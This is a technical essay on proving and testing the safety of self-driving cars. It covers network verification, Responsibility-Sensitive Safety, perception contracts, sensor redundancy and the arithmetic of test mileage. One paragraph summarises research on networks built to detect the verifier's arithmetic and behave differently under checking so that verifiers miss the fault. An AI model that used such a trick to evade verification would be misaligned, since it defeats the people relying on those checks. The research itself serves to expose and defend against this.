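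Training a network to be easier to verify tends to make it less accurate. In one set of networks reported by Ladner and colleagues, a classifier trained for pixel changes of up to 2 units labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that it was both correct and locally robust on 66.0%. For the corresponding network trained for changes of up to 8 units, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

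Each image counted in these percentages has a proof, but the percentages are statistics about a test collection, so distribution shift can make them a poor guide to performance on the road. Bensalem and colleagues concluded in 2023 that existing methods could not give provable guarantees for learned systems in open environments, and proposed aiming for statistical guarantees with stated error bounds. Verifiers can now handle larger networks, but the missing specification is as much of a problem as it was then.

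One way to describe the inputs in physical terms again is to put a second network, called a generator, in front of the camera network. The generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces the image a camera would see. The verifier can then check whether the distance estimated from the image matches the distance used to produce it. In the 2026 competition, the best tools proved that the distances matched in 8 of 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12. The proofs cover only images the generator can produce, which may exclude conditions such as low sun.

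### Checking the network and the vehicle together

A network can satisfy every property engineers specify and still not prevent a collision. In the ACAS Xu property about an approaching intruder, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they are less than a second from colliding. A strong turn changes the drone's heading by 3 degrees per second, which may not be enough to avoid the intruder. The proof rules out one absurd instruction. Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the networks' instructions avoids collisions, leaving that for later work.

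Closed-loop verification accounts for the vehicle's movement. The verifier starts with a range of possible situations and bounds the network's output for all of them. It then uses a model of the vehicle to calculate every situation that could follow a fraction of a second later, and repeats the process from those situations.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle 59 to 61 metres away at 19.5 to 20.5 m/s (about 72 km/h), and a verifier has proved that the network will command braking of between 5 and 6 m/s² throughout. After 0.1 seconds the speed lies between 18.9 and 20.0 m/s. The range of possible speeds widens from 1 m/s at the start to 4 m/s after three seconds, because the verifier must allow for the fastest car braking least and the slowest braking most. Even the fastest car with the weakest braking stops within about 42 metres, well short of the obstacle. With a smaller margin,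 the widening ranges could prevent the verifier from proving that the car stops in time, even if the real car would.

Engineers can avoid this build-up by defining a set of safe states and proving that no single step takes the system out of it. A system that starts in the set then stays there for any length of time. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, in which two to six quantities describe the system's state. The best tools proved six and found counterexamples to the other six.

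Verifiers can also use this approach with camera images, at least on a small scale. One set of problems tested a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using images from a generator. Several tools proved that the controller's output stayed close to that of a much simpler linear formula in 59 of 60 cases. Engineers can then use the formula to analyse the aircraft's movement.

### Rounding, retraining and the road

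Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 16,777,217 exactly. If it does the subtraction before adding 1, the answer is 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same image.

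Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested missed it. An attacker would need control of the network's design. Ordinary rounding errors are usually tiny, and a proof would still hold if its margin were wider than the largest possible error, but someone has to establish how large that error can be on the car's own computer.

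Rounding also affects networks that were not built to mislead a verifier, when their outputs are near a limit. On 50 adaptive cruise control problems in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN produced 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Two other tools each produced 17 counterexamples, so each must have contradicted at least one of those proofs. The organisers penalised nobody, probably because their rules accept both answers when the computed output is within 0.0001 of the limit.

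Checking the program code directly would avoid the mismatch, but the tools are not ready. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight code verifiers on 912 small test cases. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer in 11% of cases and the wrong one in 3%.

A retrained network has to be verified again, because a proof applies to one exact set of parameters. Correcting the ACAS Xu network whose output differed from the lookup table would therefore invalidate everything already proved about it. A developer can rerun all 186 ACAS Xu checks in at most about six hours. Image networks take much longer to verify. In one experiment with six image classifiers, α,β-CROWN returned no answer within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 checks. Running just those checks one after another up to the time limit would take about 35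 days.

The gap between the model of the physical world and the world itself is the hardest to close, because no calculation inside the model can reveal that it is wrong. In the braking example, if the road is slippery and the tyres can deliver only 3 m/s², the fastest car needs 70 metres to stop and hits the obstacle, even though the network commands exactly the braking that the verifier proved it would. One set of competition problems concerned the stability of a small drone and modelled its motion with a neural network trained to imitate it. The best tools proved 68 of the 80 properties, but the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate. The same difficulty arises when engineers learn a model of a water treatment plant from its operating records.

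### What a partial proof is worth

Supporters of formal methods can reply that proofs about ordinary software are also partial, yet engineers still find them valuable. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) describe Astrée, a tool aircraft developers use to prove that control programs contain no run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflows or invalid memory accesses. It can check a few million lines of code with very few false alarms. Such a proof eliminates a whole class of faults, so testers can concentrate on others, but it does not show that the aircraft is safe. A proof that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in a stated range of head-on encounters also rules out a specific fault, though on a smaller scale.

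Run-time errors are easier to specify for ordinary software than useful properties are for neural networks. The rules of a programming language define what a run-time error is, so one specification works for every program in that language. A neural network can run without any such error and still miss a pedestrian, so engineers have to write each useful property for the particular task. They can do this for cruise control or chemical dosing, but for perception they can so far prove mainly that small changes to known images do not alter the network's output.

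That limits what proof can contribute to the overall safety target. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) says critical systems must fail only around once in 100 million hours of operation, and argues that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. He sees growing interest in systems with separate modules for perception, reasoning and decisions. In a car designed this way, engineers can apply proof to the modules whose inputs are distances and speeds, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does for driving decisions, but they need other evidence that the perception module supplies those distances and speeds correctly.

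## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proof about driving decisions

Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a way around the missing specification. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set perception aside and asked how a car should drive if it already knows the position and speed of everything around it. That question involves only distances, speeds and accelerations, so they could write precise rules and prove theorems about them. They called the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

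Responsibility-Sensitive Safety aims for a car that never causes a crash. It does not require that the car never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a highway cannot stop other cars from hitting it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. The approach is modelled on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It turns that duty into five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

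### The safe following distance

The first rule needs a distance at which a car can always stop in time, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume the worst about both cars. The follower takes a reaction time *ρ* to respond, and may be accelerating at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b*_min, the weakest braking it can be sure of, while the leader brakes at *b*_max, the strongest it is assumed to manage. If the follower starts at speed *v*_r and the leader at *v*_f, three distances matter:

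- the follower covers *v*_r*ρ* + ½*aρ*² before it brakes;
- it covers (*v*_r + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b*_min while braking;
- the leader covers *v*_f² ÷ 2*b*_max before it stops.

The safe distance is the sum of the first two minus the third, or zero if that is negative:

*d* = *v*_r*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*_r + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b*_min − *v*_f² ÷ 2*b*_max

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second reaction time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 metres while braking, and the leader covers 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 43 metres, or a gap of 2.2 seconds.

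The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the most traffic a lane could carry at that spacing if every car were 5 metres long.

| Change | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 m | 1,500 |
| Reaction time of 1 second | 63 m | 1,100 |
| Follower's weakest braking 6 m/s² | 24 m | 2,500 |
| Leader's strongest braking 10 m/s² | 48 m | 1,400 |
| Leader stops instantly | 68 m | 1,000 |

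A developer who is confident in the car's own brakes can nearly halve the required following distance. But if the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² when the developer assumed at most 8 m/s², a car following at the 43-metre minimum can hit it at about 23 km/h.

### What the proof establishes

Under RSS, a situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below the safe distance. The follower must then make a *proper response*. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the reaction time, and must then brake at *b*_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped.

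The proof is by induction over time. A car sets off only when the gap to the car ahead is safe, so the gap must become unsafe before it can hit that car. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision, because the formula defines the minimum safe gap that way. The response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, which can set off again only when the gap is safe. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, for a trip of any length.

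So a car that always responds properly will never hit the car ahead, provided its measurements are correct, its brakes deliver at least *b*_min, and the car ahead neither brakes harder than *b*_max nor reverses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and conclude that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules.

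Responsibility-Sensitive Safety holds a road user responsible for a crash if it failed to make the proper response. Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, went further and claimed that a car in a "Safe State" could not cause an accident whatever other vehicles did, according to Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017). That is true only because of how the model defines responsibility. If the leader brakes harder than *b*_max, the follower may hit it from behind, but the follower has obeyed the rules and is therefore not responsible.

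The rules take little computation because a car can consider each neighbour separately. They set a limit on the car's acceleration for each neighbour, and the car obeys the strictest limit. This works only because the limits never conflict. If the rules also required a car to speed up when someone approached from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

Engineers can use RSS with a learned planner without proving anything about the planner itself. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the planner normally drives while a runtime monitor checks that the car keeps a safe distance. If the gap becomes too short, the monitor hands control to a simple program that carries out the proper response, then returns control to the planner once the gap is comfortably safe.

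### Neighbours, junctions and hidden road users

The side distance is also based on a worst case, in which both cars accelerate towards each other during the reaction time and then brake their sideways motion to zero. The distance is safe if a small margin would still separate them. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car drifting towards its neighbour must stop drifting, and a car closing in from behind must brake.

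At a junction, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other car's route. The car with priority can drive normally, but it must brake for anyone already in the way if it has enough room to stop. For example, a driver with a green light must brake for a car that is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red. Drivers must also brake for pedestrians who step into the road at a safe distance, even where cars have priority.

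Hidden road users are harder to handle. A car pulling out past a building could never move if it had to allow for a vehicle approaching at any speed, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let it assume a reasonable upper limit. A following car may also assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, as happened to the Tesla in Culver City, the follower must brake and swerve if it can. If it still crashes, it may have broken no rule. The car that swerved broke one but was not in the collision, so the definition leaves nobody clearly responsible.

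### When the assumptions fail

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can give too short a safe distance when the follower has better brakes than the leader. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but the follower can hit the leader while both are still moving. If the braking figures in the earlier example are reversed, so that the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero because the follower would stop well behind where the leader stops. But the follower needs about 2.4 metres to avoid a collision during its reaction time and the first second of braking. The original proof assumes that the leader has the stronger brakes, and Koopman and colleagues added an equation for the other case.

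Choosing the numbers is a more serious problem. Braking depends on tyres, slope, bends, brake temperature and the road surface under each wheel. For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances ranging from 1.4 metres, when the follower has excellent grip and the leader has little, to 727 metres, when the reverse is true. A car that always allowed for the worst case would keep too far back to be useful on a dry summer road. Some events also violate any plausible assumption. A leader can hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes allow, or slide backwards down an icy hill.

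One proposal is to divide the operational design domain into many small regions, such as flat dry pavement or hills that may be icy, and prove safety within each. The car then has to recognise which region it is in, using temperature, maps and other clues. This preserves the proofs without making cars stay half a kilometre apart in summer to allow for ice, but the car can still misidentify the region. If it mistakes black ice for wet pavement, it will rely on a proof that doesn't apply to ice.

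Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters, because the parameters determine both how much risk remains and how much traffic a road can carry. So far there is a voluntary standard, IEEE 2846, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2022. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, that developers must consider in a set of scenarios. IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026) records an amendment covering more scenarios and road users, as well as a separate guide to applying the standard. The group's eight voting companies include Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. IEEE excludes perception errors from the standard and says that compliance does not guarantee a safe system.

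### Blameless crashes

Avoiding blame is a weaker goal than avoiding crashes, and the difference matters most for people outside the car. The original rules let a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not run out. If a child does run out, the car could hit the child without breaking a rule. Koopman and colleagues note that treating every parked car as hiding a child would bring traffic to a standstill, but that people slow down when they see a ball roll into the street. Their regions could include such clues, which the basic formulas leave out.

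The fifth rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires a car to avoid a crash caused by someone else's mistake if it can do so without causing another. But the car plans its escape using a simple forecast of how the other vehicle will move, and the proof does not guarantee that an escape exists. The prospect of no collisions depends on everyone following the rules, so it is little help on roads full of human drivers.

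A proof of compliance also does not determine legal fault. The Benavides jury divided fault between the driver and Tesla, while RSS only establishes whether each party followed its rules. Because those rules concern avoiding collisions, they do not cover what Cruise's car should have done with a woman underneath it.

### Are redundant sensors independent?

The proof assumes correct measurements. In Tempe, Uber's software kept discarding the motion history that any rule of this kind would need. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately and set a target of no more than one safety-critical error in a billion hours. Such an error is either a miss, in which the car mistakes a dangerous situation for a safe one, or a ghost, in which it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one.

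Testing for that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving data. They propose three subsystems based on different technologies, with the majority deciding whether a situation is dangerous. If each has at most a probability *p* per hour of a miss, and the same for a ghost, then

probability of a system error ≤ 6*cp*²

The 6 comes from three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error. The factor *c* is a limit on how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would by chance, so *c* = 1 if their errors are independent. The system can then meet the target even if each subsystem makes one error of each kind in about 77,000 hours. Developers could then test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of data.

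Even a small overlap in the subsystems' errors invalidates this calculation. If a given subsystem has a 1% chance of erring when another one does, *c* is about 775, and the system could make errors at nearly 800 times the target rate. Developers can't easily rule this out by testing, because two independent subsystems would miss the same danger only about once in six billion hours.

The argument for independence is based on the physics of the sensors. Radar works in fog but can be confused by metal objects, and cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect it to make the camera miss objects and the lidar report objects that aren't there. Mobileye now uses two channels, one with cameras alone and one with radar and lidar. It says in *AV safety demands true redundancy* that each channel builds its own picture of the road and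 applies RSS to it separately. Mobileye presents the chance of missing a critical object as the product of the two channels' chances, which is correct only if *c* = 1. Two channels also can't settle a disagreement by majority vote. If the car brakes whenever either channel detects danger, it misses fewer real dangers but reacts to the false detections of both.

Recent measurements do not support full independence between camera and lidar errors. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on 187,544 labelled objects. Both detectors missed the same 31.2% of objects, compared with the 21.3% expected from their individual miss rates if the errors were independent. Distance explains part of this, since faraway objects are hard for both, but even within 10 metres of the car, the lidar detector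 missed 16% of all objects and 28% of those the camera detector missed.

The figures are not an estimate of *c* for Mobileye's cars, because they come from research detectors and most of the objects those detectors missed probably posed no danger. The ratio of about 1.5 isn't reassuring, because the ratio cannot reach 2 when a detector misses more than half of all objects. For rare errors, it can run into the thousands.

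Some of the overlap comes from the networks rather than the sensors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…*, 2021) trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting values, and still found a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. If two such networks each err on 1% of images, both err on about 0.6%, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation but did not remove it. The images were simple ones, such as handwritten characters, so the exact figure may not apply to driving.

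Channels can also fail together because of faults outside the sensors and the networks. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays data before the car combines it, and calibration errors that shift objects' positions while every sensor appears to be working normally. Separate channels help only if they do not share the faulty software or calibration. The redundancy argument is a good reason to build different channels, but it does not justify multiplying their error rates to estimate how often they fail together.

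### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois took another approach, stating how wrong perception may be before a proof fails. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this approach to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. A driver who knows the reading is never off by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping it 5 mph below the limit.

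A *perception contract* gives, for each true state *x* of the vehicle and its surroundings, a set *M*(*x*) of acceptable perception outputs. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, set out its two conditions for a chosen set of safe states:

- *conformance*: in every safe state and every environment covered, such as fog or low light, the real perception output lies in *M*(*x*);
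- *correctness*: in every safe state, whichever output in *M*(*x*) the controller receives, its response leads to another safe state.

If both hold, a vehicle that starts in a safe state remains in one. Correctness concerns only the controller and the vehicle's motion, so engineers can prove it without analysing the neural network.

In the 43-metre example, a contract might state that the measured gap never exceeds the true gap by more than 10%. The car would then have to keep a measured gap of at least 47.5 metres. Such a contract works for measurement errors, but not for an undetected truck, because there is no measured gap to correct.

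Mitra and colleagues have used contracts to verify camera-based lane keeping, automated drone landing and formation flight. Quanta Magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aircraft.

Conformance is the weak point, because researchers check it on samples of data and cannot prove it for every condition, such as every kind of fog. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) criticises earlier simplified models of perception for not accounting for the shift between the model and real data. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) partly addresses the problem by building models from data that cover the real component's behaviour with high probability, and tests the method on automatic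 emergency braking. The resulting proof has a statistical premise that still depends on representative data.

Miao and colleagues extended contracts to a moving car, which cannot look up *M*(*x*) because its true state is unknown. Their method works backwards from the perception output to all the states that could have produced it, then controls the car as if the riskiest were true. They tested it in simulation on adaptive cruise control that used two neural networks to find the lane and the car ahead in varied weather. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original system became unsafe, and it lengthened trips by only 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 failures to imperfect conformance, because another neural network estimates the possible states and sometimes leaves out the true one.

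## How much test driving would show that a car is safe

Any claim about how often a whole car will hurt someone requires samples of data, as checking a perception contract does. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated in *Driving to safety* how far a car would have to be driven to support such a claim by counting crashes. They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

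### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose a self-driving car causes deaths at a constant rate *λ* per mile, and one death makes another neither more nor less likely. The number of deaths in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, and

probability of no deaths in *n* miles = exp(−*λn*)

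To show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, the test must be so long that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of passing it:

exp(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *n* = 3.00 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

The 3.00 is the natural logarithm of 20. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial, which gives the same distance.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks. The developer would then have 10,000 cars on public roads before showing that they are safe.

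The 95% confidence level means that a car no safer than a human driver has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the chance that a car that passes is as safe as a human driver, which also depends on how likely the car was to be safe beforehand. Many cars safer than human drivers would also fail. A car with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, assuming nobody changes the car in response.

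### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

To measure the car's actual death rate, a developer has to wait for deaths to occur. A Poisson count typically varies by chance by about its square root, so after *x* deaths the 95% margin of error is 1.96 ÷ √*x* of the estimate. Reducing that margin to 20% takes about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

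Showing that a car is better than human drivers is hardest when the difference is small. If *H* is the human death rate and *λ* is the car's true rate, the required distance is

*n* = *λ* × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*H* − *λ*)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of declaring a nonexistent improvement to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers would need to be driven 11 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance and the car about 99, but the car's count could easily be ten higher or lower by chance. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the distance to 5 billion miles, but the safer car would then fail the test half the time.

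The calculation squares the difference between the two rates, so detecting a difference a quarter as large takes at least 16 times the distance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a car is 5% safer would take 215 billion miles, which their fleet would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need less driving, as these results from Kalra and Paddock show.

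| What the developer wants to show (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

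A developer could drive some of the distances in the last two columns before release, but a low crash rate does not guarantee a low death rate. The figures for human drivers are also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite one estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. Even the death rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was about 1.19 in 2024.

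### The same limit in aircraft software

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software, such as flight controls, that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the arithmetic above, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A common way to avoid such long tests was to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure probabilities, which is valid only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could verify this independence at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to multiplying the error rates of a car's camera and radar channels.

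In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a failure-free record is worth to someone who starts with no view about the failure rate. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *s* hours is

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. For the car, 275 million miles without a death would leave an even chance of at least one death in the next 275 million.

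The human death rate is much easier to test against than the aviation target because it is some 270 times higher, at about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving at 25 mph. A large fleet can drive enough miles in service, which is why Waymo's crash record is so valuable, but a developer cannot drive that many before release.

### What has to stay the same

All these distances are valid only if the car and its surroundings do not change during the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that a fatal crash would probably force a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete. Routine updates cause the same problem. A fleet that drives two million miles a month and gets new software every month never has more than two million miles on any one version.

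One possible defence is that a separate, unchanging safety system prevents most serious crashes. If it does, the overall death rate might stay roughly constant while the learned software improves. Zhao and colleagues call this only a first approximation, because updating the learned software also changes which mistakes the safety system has to catch.

Another option is to model the improvement with software reliability growth models, which fit a trend to past failures and extrapolate it. Zhao and colleagues applied several of these models to 51 months of Waymo's test data, which contained 528 disengagements, or occasions when control passed to the human driver. After correcting the models for their past forecasting errors, they estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Such forecasts help in planning tests, but they can't support a safety claim about the latest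 version. An update might make the car far more dangerous, and the forecast would not change until the car started failing.

Conditions have to stay the same as well, so a fleet tested mostly on dry suburban roads provides little evidence about snow.

The last assumption, independence, is easy to overlook. Uber's test cars had driven the same 11-mile loop in Tempe about 50,000 times. Those runs shared junctions, lane markings and a map, so they were much weaker evidence of safety than the same number of miles spread over many cities. Failures can also come in clusters, for example when a faulty map makes every car in a fleet hit the same kerb.

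### Starting from a defensible belief

Developers usually have evidence besides test miles, such as simulations, proofs about parts of the system or experience with similar cars. An assessor can use Bayesian inference to combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor expresses the earlier evidence as a prior (a set of probabilities for the possible death rates) and then updates it with the test results.

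With few or no deaths in the test, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. An assessor may be able to defend "I am 90% sure the rate is below this target" but have no grounds for dividing that 90% among the rates below the target. Filling in the rest of the prior with a mathematically convenient curve adds assumptions that could be dangerously optimistic.

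Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. In their main example there are two:

- there is a 90% chance that the car's death rate is at most 1.09 per 10 billion miles, which is 100 times better than human drivers;
- the rate cannot be below one per 10¹⁵ miles, because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre or engine failure.

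Infinitely many priors fit these statements. Zhao and colleagues proved that the one that leaves the least confidence after testing puts all the probability on two death rates. If the test ends without a death, the 90% goes on the target itself, because any lower rate would make a clean record more likely, and the record would then raise confidence in the car more. The remaining 10% goes just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect.

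For this prior, after *n* miles without a death,

odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × exp[(*p* − *ε*)*n*]

where *p* is the human death rate and *ε* is the target. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The odds start at 9 to 1, so the test only has to slightly more than double them, and that takes 69 million miles. An assessor who begins with 10% confidence starts at 1 to 9, has to multiply the odds by 171 and needs 476 million miles. With a starting confidence of about 50%, the required distance is close to RAND's 275 million.

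The saving depends on being 90% sure, before road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on a simple safety system that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the method, also finds a substantial benefit only where the design justifies strong expectations before testing. It's hard to see what would justify such expectations for a car whose safety depends mainly on learned perception, and Zhao and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. The developer's own confidence is a poor substitute for the reasons Leveson gave in criticising safety cases.

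A single death during testing greatly increases the mileage needed. To support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about 186 million miles if nobody dies and 3.9 billion if one person does. After a death, the 90% in the worst prior moves to the lowest rate allowed, one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost certainly not have killed anyone during the test, so the death is very strong evidence against that rate.

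This also makes the result sensitive to the assessor's choice of the lowest possible rate, which hardly mattered before. If the assessor had set it at one per 10¹² miles, the required distance after a death would be about 2.2 billion miles, and few people could say whether that limit or the original one is right.

### When the records leave out the kind of failure

A conservative prior is not enough if the test records lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined a runtime monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger, but an operating log may record only that it failed.

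They used a prior like the one above, with failures counted per decision. As long as the monitor never fails, the missing detail makes no difference. If it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who does not know the type of failure needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. An assessor who knows the type, and has separate evidence of how rare each type can be, needs about 10 trillion more. If the assessor knows the type but has evidence only about the two types combined, no number of correct decisions is enough.

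Counterintuitively, more information leads to a harsher verdict. This happens because the worst-case prior can include a reliable monitor that almost never misses a danger and fails only through false alarms. If the log records a miss, the reliable monitor is practically ruled out, and an unreliable one becomes the better explanation. If the log records only "one failure", the reliable monitor is still a good explanation, because the failure could have been a false alarm.

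When the types of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every possible mixture and report the lowest confidence. For two failures, the possible mixtures are two misses, two false alarms, or one of each. Recording each failure's type would be better, but it takes work. When a monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking before deciding whether it was a false alarm.

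The failure rates are illustrative and do not translate directly into crashes per mile. The lesson still applies to road data because a total such as "37 crashes and incidents" can combine very different failures.

They also tested what happens if the assessor doubts that the outcomes are independent. Confidence rises at first as correct decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero even though the monitor has never failed. This is because, after an extremely long run without failures, the worst-case explanation is that the monitor fails often in some conditions but has been operating in a long spell of easy ones. The stronger the assessor's grounds for assuming independence, the longer it takes for confidence to fall.

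### Testing scenarios in place of miles

Most miles are uneventful, so developers try to focus testing on situations that matter for safety. In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a type of situation, such as another car cutting in, by a few quantities, like the gap between the cars and their difference in speed. They then test cases with specific values of these quantities in simulation or on a closed track.

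Even if a car passes every test case, engineers cannot estimate its crash rate without knowing how often each type of scenario occurs on the road. Similarly, a pedestrian detector's overall error rate depends on how much it is used at night.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that developers who use scenario-based testing do not yet know when they have tested enough, how much risk remains afterwards, whether scenario tests improve safety more than ordinary driving would, or how errors in a simulator affect the result. Strigini co-wrote the paper, and much of its argument comes from decades of research on software testing.

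The paper shows mathematically that neither random driving nor scenario testing always improves safety more. In one example, each method gets 10,000 tests. Random driving encounters scenarios as often as they occur on the road, while scenario testing runs 100 tests on each of 100 types of scenario. The car has one of two flaws.

| | Rare flaw | Common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving in the affected type | 0.01% | 20% |
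| Failures within that type | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that random driving reveals it | 5% | 86% |
| Chance that scenario tests reveal it | 99% | 10% |

The scenario tests almost always find the rare flaw and usually miss the common one, which causes 40 times as many failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a long list of faults like these would make little difference to safety.

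Scenario tests also cover only the situations someone has listed, and Uber's software designers had made no provision for jaywalking. Adding ever stranger situations is not enough. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

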